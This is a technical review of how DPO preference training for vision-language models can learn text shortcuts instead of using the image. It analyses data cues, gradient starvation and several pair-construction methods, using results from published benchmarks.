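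Response length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen response was longer in 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs, but when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, accuracy fell only slightly. They found that the hallucinations inserted in POVID often added descriptive details that the question had not asked for, and that the models learned to score responses with such details lower. Cues like this are much harder to remove than a difference in length because nobody knows all of them.

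### Length as a worked case

Still, the effect of length on DPO is better documented than that of any other text cue. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a text-only model with 2.8 billion parameters on two public preference datasets. In the dialogue dataset, preferred responses were about 5% longer than rejected ones on average (79.6 versus 75.7 tokens). After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long.

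The implicit reward hardly correlated with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward on answers that the trained model wrote. A check only on pairs like those in the training data would therefore not have revealed this correlation.

In the dialogue experiment, the answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Park and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. When the chosen response is longer, this term supplies part of the margin, so training pushes the model less towards longer responses. In that run the win rate kept rising over two epochs. They hypothesise that ordinary DPO quickly learns length and then fails to learn subtler features of quality. The evidence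 comes from one small model and a judge that favours long answers, so I think the hypothesis is plausible but not established.

The data may not be the only cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims to prove that the optimisation itself is sensitive to length, and reports that correcting for this made outputs 10–40% shorter.

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so training can change more terms in a longer response. This is consistent with the claim in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*.

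### How an easy cue slows learning about the image

A pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so a text cue can reduce the weight to almost nothing before the model has learned anything from the photo. Once the cue has given the pair a margin of 3, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047. The pair then contributes little to training, even though the model still needs the photo to be right about what it shows.

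*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses it for the cross-entropy loss, which has the same form as the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(M)$. In one demonstration, a small network had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only their horizontal position, although their vertical position was also informative.

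The formal definition concerns the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

When a network can learn from two features, making one stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. *Gradient Starvation* proves this for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a binary task and with a network that behaves as a linear function of its weights. A vision-language model in DPO training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem makes starvation likely there but does not prove it.

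A calculation that is not from either paper shows how severe the effect might be. Suppose a text cue is right in a fraction $p$ of pairs and the model has learned to use it as well as possible. Pairs that follow the cue then have weight $1-p$, and exceptions have weight $p$. The average weight, $2p(1-p)$, is the push on an image feature that is right in every pair. If the cue is right in 90% of pairs, the push is 0.18, over a third of the initial 0.5, and half of it comes from the 10% of pairs that are exceptions. If the cue is right in 99.5% of pairs, like the text in POVID, the push is 0.01.

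The severity of starvation therefore depends on how reliable the cue is. If the cue is right 90% of the time, enough training should still teach the model to use the photo, unless it memorises the exceptions first. At 99.5%, training will probably end long before the model learns to do so.

Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that models learn the text cue first because an image contains a lot of fine detail, and the few details that matter are harder to pick out than a pattern in a short text. They also tested a remedy that trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and weights each pair by $\mathcal{L}_t/(\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t)$, where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss and $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's. This gives less weight to pairs that the text already explains. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the model's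 own dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This is what one would expect if easy text cues had been keeping the model from learning to use the image.

### Causal use of the image

A model uses the image causally if changing the relevant visual fact changes its response and changing only irrelevant features does not. For the question about the bowl, replacing the lemons with apples should change the answer, but replacing the tablecloth should not. The definition needs both conditions because a model that answers "lemons" whenever the tablecloth is blue depends on the image but not on the fruit.

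The definition is about interventions, which ordinary preference data don't include. Suppose an annotator sees a photo of lemons and chooses the response "lemons" over another response. Nobody records which of the two the annotator would have chosen if the photo had shown apples. A reward that always favours "lemons" fits this pair as well as a reward that favours the fruit in the photo.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the text-only version of this problem. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the annotator's choice as its outcome. Each annotator has a potential outcome for every possible treatment, but the data contain only the outcomes of treatments that actually occurred. Three assumptions are enough to infer the others:

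- Consistency: the recorded choice is the annotator's potential outcome for the treatment they received.
- Unconfoundedness: no hidden factor, such as expertise, influences both which texts a person judges and what they prefer.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring.

No dataset could cover every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require positivity only for the features that determine the reward, meaning that every combination of those features must have some chance of occurring. They do not discuss images, but the condition extends directly to them. If the prompt includes a photo, the data must contain some responses that sound right but contradict the photo, among both the chosen and the rejected responses.

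*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) uses a slightly different setup, in which the prompt is context and only the pair of responses is the treatment. This is enough to study which response people prefer, but to study whether the image matters, the treatment must also include the image.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated preferences that depended on a response's truthfulness and on how well it followed instructions, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new pairs fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. In a vision-language dataset, sounding plausible and matching the photo are likely to be correlated in the same way, and a test on similar data would not show which of the two the model had learned.

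They recommend collecting data through targeted interventions instead of relying on whatever pairs are available. For the bowl of fruit, this means changing the fruit in the image while keeping the question and responses the same.

### When plain DPO has to use the image

DPO can still teach a model to use images. Suppose every pair of responses appears twice, once with a photo that makes "lemons" the chosen response and once with a photo that makes "apples" the chosen one. Because the text is the same both times, it doesn't help predict which response was chosen, so $H(L\mid t)$ is 0.693, the same as guessing.

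A model that ignores the image gives "lemons" the same margin $a$ over "apples" for both photos. Its average loss is $\tfrac12[-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-a)]$, which is lowest at $a=0$, where it is about 0.69. With a margin of 3 it would be 1.55. Memorising the text doesn't help, because the same text comes with both labels. The model can only get the loss below 0.69 by using the photo, and the ordinary DPO loss is enough to make the model use it.

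The limit therefore lies in which combinations the data cover and in what the model learns first. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, likewise object that the responses in DPO pairs often differ in wording and style rather than in visual facts, which is a complaint about the data. (They also propose a new loss, built on pairs in which each response is right for one image and wrong for the other.)

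Having only some of the pairs in swapped form still helps, but less. If a fifth of the pairs are in swapped form and the rest have a 90% text cue, the cue is right 82% of the time, and the lowest loss a model can reach without the image rises from 0.325 to 0.47. This assumes that the text doesn't reveal which pairs are swapped. If it does, for example because all the swapped pairs have short questions, the model can keep using the cue on the other pairs, and the lowest loss rises only to 0.40.

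Even fully swapped data ensure only that the model relies on some difference between the photos. If the apples always sit on a wooden table and the lemons on a white one, the model can reach a loss near zero by using only the table.

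## What have experiments found about preference training and the image?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether DPO depends on the images by training Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, the version trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

Bunny could therefore make the same gains from DPO on this test without the images. The trained model may still be able to use images, because Bunny had already learned to interpret them from two million image-text pairs and 695,000 instruction examples, and three passes over 10,000 preference pairs may not have erased that ability.

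### How training on text can improve answers about images

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about two photos. Its log-odds of "yes" are +5 for the photo where "yes" is right and +1 for the photo where "no" is right, so it answers "yes" to both. If training lowers the log-odds by 3 whatever the photo shows, they become +2 and −2, and both answers are right. The log-odds for the two photos still differ by 4, so the model depends on the image no more than before. It could learn such a shift from text alone, for instance if the chosen responses claim less than the rejected ones.

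In *V-DPO*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B with plain DPO on 5,000 human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V. On POPE, where half of the correct answers are "yes", the share of "yes" answers fell from 54.2% to 47.9%, and the F1 score rose from 86.0 to 87.1. On HallusionBench, the share of questions that the model answered correctly for every version of the image rose from 13.2% to 16.7%. A change in how readily the model says "yes" could explain some or all of these improvements.

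### How much did DPO improve the scores?

In the Bunny experiment, the average grade on MMHalBench rose only slightly, from 2.11 out of 6 before preference training to 2.28 after DPO with images. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 2, which is plausible on this scale, the average over 96 questions has a standard error of about 0.2, roughly the size of the gain. The result is therefore also compatible with DPO having had little effect in either version. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report one score per method, without error bars.

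The overall score is an average over eight types of question, with 12 questions each. The score for questions about the environment in the picture rose from 2.25 to 4.25, which adds 0.25 to the overall average, more than the entire gain. Scores for the other seven types fell slightly on average. They fell from 3.92 to 3.25 for questions about objects' attributes and from 2.17 to 1.42 for comparisons, but rose from 0.83 to 1.50 for questions with a false premise about the image.

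Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs and found that standard DPO did not improve steadily on MMHalBench as pairs were added. Their own method, which adds a comparison between two images, did improve with more pairs, so these data can produce gains on this benchmark. They conclude that more pairs will not stop the model from neglecting the image. One would expect this result if the model quickly learns the text cues and then gains little from further pairs, but the experiment covers only one small model and one benchmark.

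DPO with the same data raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 57% to 65%, or about eight more answers out of 96. Wu, Sun and colleagues report the same increase from a similar sample of pairs. The table compares this result with other DPO runs on the same base model.

| Study | Training pairs | Hallucination rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | 10,000 from Silkie | 57% | 65% |
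| Wu, Sun and colleagues | About 10,000 from VLFeedback | 57% | 65% |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues | About 11,000 with minimally different images | 57% | 53% |
| Xie and colleagues | 5,000 from RLHF-V | 62% | 60% |
| Xie and colleagues | 5,000 synthetic | 62% | 59% |

The studies all use the same kind of loss, so DPO does not inevitably cause the increase. Whether the rate rises or falls seems to depend on the preference pairs, though the studies also differ in other training settings. The measurements are also rough. The untrained model's rate is 57% in two of the studies and 62% in the third, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that put it at 54%. Differences between evaluations can therefore be as large as the increase after DPO, though comparisons within one study are more reliable.

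Other benchmarks do not show that DPO makes LLaVA worse in general. In the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, DPO reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object from 54.7% to 49.0%. On AMBER, it raised coverage from 51.8% to 55.1% and barely changed the hallucination rate. Wu, Sun and colleagues found that DPO on VLFeedback raised the same model's score on LLaVABench, a test of open-ended conversation about images, from 61.2 to 68.1. It lowered the model's accuracy by about two points on each of CVBench and MMVP, two tests of visual perception. Their second base model, LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, had a similar gain in conversation but improved slightly on both perception tests.

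### Captions that are less likely with the right image

Wu, Sun and colleagues also tested a model before any preference training, using 1,000 examples from CounterCurate, a dataset of image pairs that differ in a particular detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. They measured the model's perplexity on a caption that fits only one of the two images. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

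The caption was most likely with no image, less likely with the wrong image, and least likely with the matching image, where one would expect it to be most likely. Wu, Sun and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to disregard visual information. However, a model that completely ignored the image would give the caption the same perplexity in every condition, so the images did affect this model, but in an unhelpful direction.

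The comparison with no image may partly reflect style. A picture might make a model tuned for conversation more likely to produce a full sentence, such as "The image shows a dog", and less likely to produce a bare caption. Style would not explain why the right image did worse than the wrong one. That is possibly because editing or generation software made many of the contrasting images, so the two images can differ in more than the detail in the caption.

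Perplexity also averages over the whole caption. If the matching image makes the word "dog" eight times more likely in a ten-token caption, but makes each of the other nine tokens 21% less likely, the effects cancel. The model could then name the right animal when asked, even though the caption as a whole is no more likely with the matching image. The test is therefore weak evidence about the model's answers and no evidence about how DPO affects them.

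### What DPO changes with and without the image

Before and after training, Xie and colleagues computed how much higher the log-probability of an accurate response was than that of a paired hallucinated one. They did this both with the image and with zeros in place of the visual input.

Before preference training, the distribution of these gaps had the same shape with and without the image. Xie and colleagues conclude that the language prior dominated the model's choice between the responses. The result suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the distribution could keep its shape even if the image changed the gap for many pairs, raising it for some and lowering it for others.

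After DPO, the gap without the image had shifted by 7.58, which changes the odds by a factor of almost 2,000 from text alone. At the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, the text part of the margin is about 0.76. So DPO taught this model a preference that doesn't need the image. V-DPO, the paper's variant with a term for the image's influence, shifted the gap by 6.35 without the image and 19.17 with it, so roughly a third of what V-DPO taught the model about these pairs was available without the image.

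For pairs with one response and two images, a gap computed without the images is always zero because the text is the same, so any shift must come from the images. The shift was 9.37 after DPO and 11.01 after V-DPO. The synthetic training data included such pairs, so "DPO" here means the DPO loss applied to pairs of images as well as pairs of responses. With those data, the loss made the response depend more on the image.

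The shifts come from one seven-billion-parameter model, and if Xie and colleagues measured them on training pairs, memorisation may explain part of them. Zeros are also an unusual input for a vision-language model, so the probabilities it gives with them may differ from those it would give without an image.

### Reward models that judge by the text

A reward model trained on preference pairs has the same incentive to use text cues as a model trained with DPO, because the two losses have the same form. But the reward model computes its score with an extra output layer, while DPO uses the probabilities of the response's tokens, so results on reward models apply to DPO only by analogy.

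Li, Wen and colleagues found that reward models trained without images did nearly as well as those trained with them. They also tested the models trained with images after taking the images away. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 4.6 points for VLFeedback, 2.7 for RLHF-V and 1.2 for POVID, so these models could usually identify the preferred response without the image. They may still have used the images when they had them, because a model can use both text and image and lose little accuracy when one is missing if both point to the same response.

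Results on other datasets are more informative because the text cues often fail there. In one such test, the model trained on POVID was right on only 47.8% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

Even so, these reward models could pick better answers. Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. On a version of MMHalBench whose grader also sees the image, the average score rose from 3.26 without selection to 3.70 with the reward model trained on VLFeedback, 3.55 with RLHF-V and 3.43 with POVID. A better hallucination score is therefore weak evidence that the training signal depended on the image. Selection also lowered some scores. The POVID model reduced the LLaVABench score from 73.3 to 69.6, and the RLHF-V model reduced the score on MM-Vet, a general test, from 43.4 to 39.9.

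### Newer models with the image missing or contradicted

Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 are small and old, but much larger models can also do well without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six visual benchmarks without the images or any warning that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones at the high end.

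Some of the accuracy that models keep without images is chance. If a model scores 80% with images on questions with four options, random guessing would score 25%, which is 31% of that. Much of the rest comes from the benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they tested and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. Such questions evidently contain many clues to the answer, so a high score without images does not show that a model would ignore an image if it had one.

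The models' failure to notice the missing image is a separate problem. On Phantom-0, a set of visual questions in 20 categories with the images removed, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. Prompts typical of benchmark evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess than when it answered as if the image were there. None of these experiments compares a model before and after preference training, so they cannot show how much preference training contributes to the behaviour.

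*Mirage Probes* (2026) uses a similar comparison to label individual answers, and tests whether the labels can be recovered from the model's internal representations. The paper treats the label only as a proxy for image use, since a model may use the image and still give the same answer it would give without it.

Questions that contradict the image avoid this ambiguity, because the plausible answer and the correct one differ. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built such a test with two sets of 3,000 images in *When Prompts Override Vision*. For each image, they chose an absent object that would fit the scene, such as a baseball cap in a photo of a baseball game. They asked whether the object was there and, in a separate question, asked about it as if it were, such as which logo is on the cap.

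On the first set of images, InternVL3.5-8B recognised objects that were present 98.6% of the time and correctly rejected unrelated objects 94.1% of the time. It rejected the plausible but absent object in 64.9% of cases, but when the question presupposed that object, it corrected the false premise in only 41.6%. So for at least 23% of the images, it correctly denied that the object was there when asked directly but accepted it when the question presupposed it, and better visual recognition was not needed to avoid those errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B corrected the false premise in 64.8% of cases and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 6.3%.

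Khayatan and colleagues tested these models as their developers released them. InternVL3.5's training includes preference optimisation and LLaVA-1.5's does not, but the models differ in so many other ways that comparing their results cannot show the effect of preference optimisation.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) isolates preference training, but with a different aim. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on 1,834 preference pairs in which the image contained false evidence. The chosen response gave the true answer, and the rejected one followed the image. The model was then tested on conflicting evidence in an image and in text, presented in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, the model's rate of following misleading images fell from 41.1% to 38.2%.

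This small change could mean either that the model had become better at detecting false evidence or that it relied less on images in general. The results for the separate orders favour the second explanation, because DPO reduced the image's dominance over the text in one order and increased the text's existing dominance in the other.

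## Can better response pairs make the image matter?

One can change the response pairs instead of the DPO loss. The fewer clues the text gives about which response is preferred, the worse a model does without the image and the more it gains from using it. Each way of building such pairs removes some text clues and leaves others.

### Correcting only the wrong detail

The human corrections that Yu and colleagues collected for RLHF-V (2023) leave most of each description unchanged, so length and tone barely help to identify the chosen response. The corrected words can still follow a pattern, and Li, Wen and colleagues' reward model, trained without images, could usually pick the chosen response in these pairs.

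Suppose a model tends to answer "apples" whenever it is unsure about a bowl of fruit. Annotators correct it when it is wrong, so the rejected response always contains "apples" and the chosen one contains "lemons", "pears" or "oranges". When the bowl does hold apples, there is nothing to correct, so "apples" never appears in a chosen response. The responses in each pair differ by only one word, but a model can order every pair correctly just by making "apples" less likely, whatever the image shows.

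Suppose the reference model's log-odds of "apples" over "lemons" are +1 for a photo of lemons and +5 for a photo of apples. If training lowers both by 8, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls from 0.693 to 0.371, and the log-odds become −7 and −3. The model now identifies the lemons correctly but mistakes the apples for lemons. A shift of 3 would have made both answers correct, but the loss keeps falling as the shift grows.

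One repair is to build pairs from the model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) do this for medical scans in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*. If the model's answer is wrong, they replace only the wrong phrase and use the original as the rejected response. If it is right, they use it as the chosen response and create the rejected one by changing the decisive phrase to something plausible but false. For chest X-ray reports, the editing model may change at most two or three words per sentence. Because the syntax stays the same and the edited text can be either the chosen or the rejected response, signs of editing are a less reliable cue to which response is preferred.

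The remaining cue is how often each answer is true. If 70% of the bowls hold apples and every pair sets "apples" against "lemons", then "apples" is the preferred answer in 70% of the pairs. A model that ignores the image can then get its loss no lower than 0.61, which is a big improvement over corrections alone, where it could get close to zero. But the medical test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions, so a model that has learned which findings are common would also score better on the test.

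Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared three kinds of pairs on HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, using the same loss each time. The scores match those they report for plain DPO. SLAKE and VQA-RAD are sets of questions about scans. The figures for the untrained model are calculated from its separate scores on closed and open questions.

| Pairs | SLAKE accuracy | VQA-RAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
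| No preference training | about 55% | about 57% |
| Reference answer chosen, model's own answer rejected | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both in the short style of the reference answers | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both in the model's own style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Training on pairs with mismatched styles barely changed the model's medical accuracy, although its answers shrank to the length of the reference answers and its implicit reward ordered more pairs correctly. Matching the styles improved results on both tests. It is less clear whether the shared style should be the model's own, because the two tests gave conflicting results.

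The full method, FIRE-MPO, changes the standard loss by rewarding only the phrases that differ between the two responses, penalizing drift from the reference model, and adding a term with a corrupted scan. It raised the average over three datasets from 61.2 to 69.7, compared with 64.5 for plain DPO on the same kind of pairs. Without the corrupted scans the average was 69.3, so almost all of the gain came from the text side. These accuracy scores don't show how much of the gain depends on the scan.

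Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, object to small edits for a different reason. They argue that two nearly identical responses produce nearly identical gradients in the parameters that process the image, which leaves DPO little difference to train on. They assume that the gradient changes smoothly with the edit distance between the texts, but replacing "lemons" with "apples" is a tiny edit that changes which visual features matter. A small gradient about the fruit may also be more useful than a large one about style. They also assume that whoever makes the edit has no further access to the image, but RLHF-V's annotators corrected descriptions against the photo.

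### Rejected responses from a weakened image

Several methods from 2024 produced rejected responses by weakening the image given to the model. POVID took rejected responses from the model when it received a distorted image, and also used GPT-4V to insert plausible errors into reference answers. BPO likewise used both weakened images and errors written by a language model. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* proposed masking the image while the model writes the rejected response.

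If the bowl is too blurred to recognise, the model relies on its language prior and writes "apples". The rejected response then contains a mistake the model really makes, in its own words, whereas an error inserted by another model may stand out from the surrounding text. The remaining cue is that the answers most likely under the prior appear too often among the rejected responses.

How strong this cue is can be worked out in a simple case, which does not come from these papers. Suppose the chosen response is the model's answer to a clear photo and the rejected one is its answer with the photo hidden completely. Let $\bar p(a)$ be how often the model gives answer $a$ across all the clear photos, and $p_0(a)$ how often it gives that answer without a photo. For a pair with the answers $a$ and $b$, the text alone gives these odds:

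$$\frac{P(a\text{ is chosen})}{P(b\text{ is chosen})}=\frac{\bar p(a)\,p_0(b)}{\bar p(b)\,p_0(a)}$$

If the model answers "apples" equally often with and without photos, and likewise "lemons", the text gives no clue to which response was chosen. But if half the bowls hold apples, and the model reads clear photos correctly but guesses "apples" 90% of the time without a photo, then "lemons" is the chosen response in 90% of the pairs where the answers differ. Pairs with identical answers provide no training signal. The cue therefore comes from the mismatch between the model's guesses and what the photos show, which a dataset builder could measure and correct by rebalancing the pairs.

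Text-only accuracy on POVID's pairs was almost perfect, which shows that inserted errors can leave much stronger cues. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, re-tested the published POVID model, which starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Object HalBench, 45.8% of the POVID model's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, down from 51.4%, but its hallucination rate on MMHalBench was still 57%. Its accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations between objects fell from 58.5% to 55.5%.

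BPO had a larger effect on descriptions. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, evaluated BPO's published weights, also built on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found that the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.7% to 43.3%. AMBER coverage rose from 51.0% to 58.4%, so the model did not hallucinate less simply by describing less. However, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 45.3% on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, and from 66.1% to 57.8% on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test. Some of the GQA loss may come from a change in answer format, but these scores are hard to reconcile with a general improvement in reading images.

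### Giving easy pairs less influence

Qiu and colleagues blame such losses on easy pairs, in which the chosen and rejected responses are obviously different. They keep BPO's 180,000 pairs and estimate the difficulty of each in two ways. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, gives one score to the chosen response and one to the rejected. LLaVA-1.5-7B gives the log-probability of each response with the image in view. A large gap in favour of the chosen response marks the pair as easy. After putting both gaps on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging them, with more weight on whichever model orders the pairs better, they add 1 and use the result $\hat\beta$ to scale the margin:

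$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DA\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\hat\beta M)$$

An easy pair therefore has a $\hat\beta$ near 2 and a hard one a $\hat\beta$ near 1. The paper describes this as giving easy pairs less weight, but at the start of training it gives them more. All margins are zero then, so the gradient is proportional to $\hat\beta$ and is about twice as large for the easiest pairs as for the hardest. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.2, an easy pair has the smaller gradient only after the log-odds between its responses have moved by about 4.4. Once they have moved by 10, its gradient is about a third of a hard pair's after the same shift. The method therefore limits how far training goes on an easy pair.

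DA-DPO also doesn't target pairs that are easy *because of the text*. A clear photo of lemons with the responses "lemons" and "apples" may be very easy for CLIP, but only because CLIP is given the photo. Such a pair could teach a model to use the image. The reweighting by Li, Wen and colleagues comes closer to targeting text-easy pairs, because it measures difficulty with a text-only model. LLaVA's score also depends on length, since it sums log-probabilities over tokens and so tends to rate a pair as easy when the chosen response is shorter. DA-DPO therefore doesn't remove any particular text cue, though it may limit how far the model exploits one.

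DA-DPO still did better than plain DPO on most tests. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on BPO's pairs, its AMBER hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 28.0% with DA-DPO, compared with 35.7% for plain DPO. Its accuracy was 59.8% on GQA and 64.8% on SEED-Bench, so DA-DPO avoided most of the accuracy loss that plain DPO caused on these two tests. On 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, the MMHalBench hallucination rate rose from 57% to 65% with plain DPO and fell to 53% with DA-DPO. On LLaVA-RLHF's human-labelled pairs, however, the rate was 57% with plain DPO and 59% with DA-DPO.

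Part of this may come from a higher $\beta$ rather than from difficulty. Because $\hat\beta$ is always at least 1, DA-DPO raises the effective $\beta$ for every pair, from 0.2 to about 0.3 on average, and a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. A plain DPO run with $\beta=0.3$ would separate the two explanations.

Qiu and colleagues also sorted the pairs by difficulty and trained with plain DPO on each quarter separately. When they sorted with CLIP, training on the hardest quarter lowered the Object HalBench rate to 41.3%, while training on the easiest left it at 52.7%, close to the untrained model's 54.7%. This fits the idea that responses should differ only subtly. But sorting with LLaVA showed no clear trend, and the AMBER hallucination rate was slightly above the untrained model's for all four CLIP-sorted quarters. Deleting the easiest pairs didn't work well either.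 With half of them gone, GQA accuracy rose from 45.3% to 56.3%, but SEED-Bench accuracy fell from 57.7% to 52.2%.

### Letting the model write both responses

When a stronger model or a person writes the chosen response and the model in training writes the rejected one, the writing style can reveal which response is which. Lim and colleagues' AVES-DPO avoids this by having the model correct itself. They break the model's image description into objects, attributes and relations, and use pairs of other vision models to check each item, accepting a verdict only if both agree. The model then rewrites its description to remove or replace the errors and add details it had left out. The new text goes through the same checks, and they discard the example if it still fails after three rounds (five for the larger model). The loss is ordinary DPO, with the first description as the rejected response.

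The paper compares the model's own corrections with GPT-4V's, using 5,200 pairs from each source to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 51.4% to 38.4% with GPT-4V's corrections and to 12.2% with the model's own. On AMBER, it fell from 32.5% to 31.7% and 12.6%, respectively. Style may not be the whole reason for the difference, because the self-corrections had passed repeated checks by other models, and the paper describes no such checks for GPT-4V's corrections.

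Zhang and colleagues also favour responses from the model itself. They argue that DPO can't learn from a chosen response that the reference model would almost never write, because its implicit reward would go to infinity and the pair's gradient to zero. This is mistaken, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Any response, however unlikely, therefore has an implicit reward of zero at the start, and the pair has the usual weight of 0.5. The better argument for self-written pairs is that they give the model less style to learn.

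In AVES-DPO's pairs, a model can still recognize the chosen response by its caution. The chosen response contains only what the checkers accepted, while the rejected first draft contains things the model habitually invents, such as a chair in a street scene. A model can therefore lower the loss by mentioning fewer of the things that usually appear in such scenes, whether or not they are there. AMBER coverage fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, despite the step that adds details, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 7.1% to 3.3%. By these figures, for every 100 objects the annotators had listed, the model mentioned roughly ten fewer real objects and two or three fewer invented ones. It dropped a much larger share of its invented objects than of its real ones, but most of the objects it dropped were really there. The larger proportional drop in invented objects could come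 from better use of the image or from a learned habit of leaving out objects that the model tends to invent.

The drawback is clearer in the 13-billion-parameter version. Its Object HalBench rate fell from 50.4% to 11.3%, but its MMHalBench hallucination rate rose from 54% to 58%. Its score on MME, a general test of perception, fell from 1,528 to 1,364, and its score on the part of MME that tests reading text in images fell from 132.5 to 72.5. The 7-billion-parameter model's MME score rose from 1,456 to 1,491.

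SENTINEL (2025) also builds pairs from the model's own output, but does so sentence by sentence. In the re-test by Lim and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 12.6% on Object HalBench, against 51.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It too covered less of the image (43.7% against 50.5%), and its accuracy on AMBER's relation questions was almost ten points lower.

### P²-DPO: the same model with a better and a worse view

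P²-DPO, by Zhang and colleagues, combines responses the model writes itself with altered images. It targets cases where the model attends to the right part of the image but still answers wrongly, and cases where a little noise in the image changes the answer. It uses images and questions from RLHF-V but not its human corrections.

To find the attended region, they prompt the model to locate the relevant area and then answer, and record which image patches receive attention. They then search windows of several sizes for the area where attention stands out most from its surroundings. In the photo of lemons, this would ideally be the bowl. The model writes the chosen response when given the photo and an enlarged crop of the bowl, and the rejected response when the bowl is partly erased. DPO then compares both responses under the original photo, so the model has to reach the better answer without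 the crop.

With the noise method, the rejected response comes from a photo with Gaussian noise added, and the chosen one comes from the clean photo, using a decoding rule that favours tokens whose scores are higher with the clean photo than with the noisy one. Here DPO compares the two responses given the *noisy* photo. That makes sense as long as the lemons are still visible through the noise. If the noise hid them, the pair would reward the model for guessing.

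After filtering, 5,446 of 5,733 pairs remained. As a check, another language model compared the responses with RLHF-V's human answers and flagged 510 of the original pairs because the chosen response was poor or worse than the rejected one. The filter had removed 236 of those but kept the other 274, so about 5% of the remaining pairs probably have a bad label.

Since one model wrote all the responses, the writer's identity is no longer a cue. The mean perplexities are also nearly equal, at 1.76 for chosen and 1.79 for rejected responses. But the chosen response about the attended region comes from a special prompt, which could make its wording recognizable. With the bowl erased, the model may also guess "apples" too often, as in the calculation above. A text-only classifier trained on these pairs would show how much such cues matter.

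Zhang and colleagues themselves say that standard DPO learns a "purely correlational signal" from the attended-region pairs. They therefore add a calibration loss, in which $m^+$ is the photo with the crop and $m^-$ the photo with the region erased:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{calib}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m^+,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m^-,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m^+,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m^-,q)}\right)$$

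The second fraction depends only on the frozen reference model, so it is fixed for each pair. Training can lower this loss only by making the chosen response more dependent on the visible region, either by raising the response's probability with the crop or by lowering it with the region erased. Because P²-DPO changes the standard loss, its overall results do not isolate the effect of the pairs.

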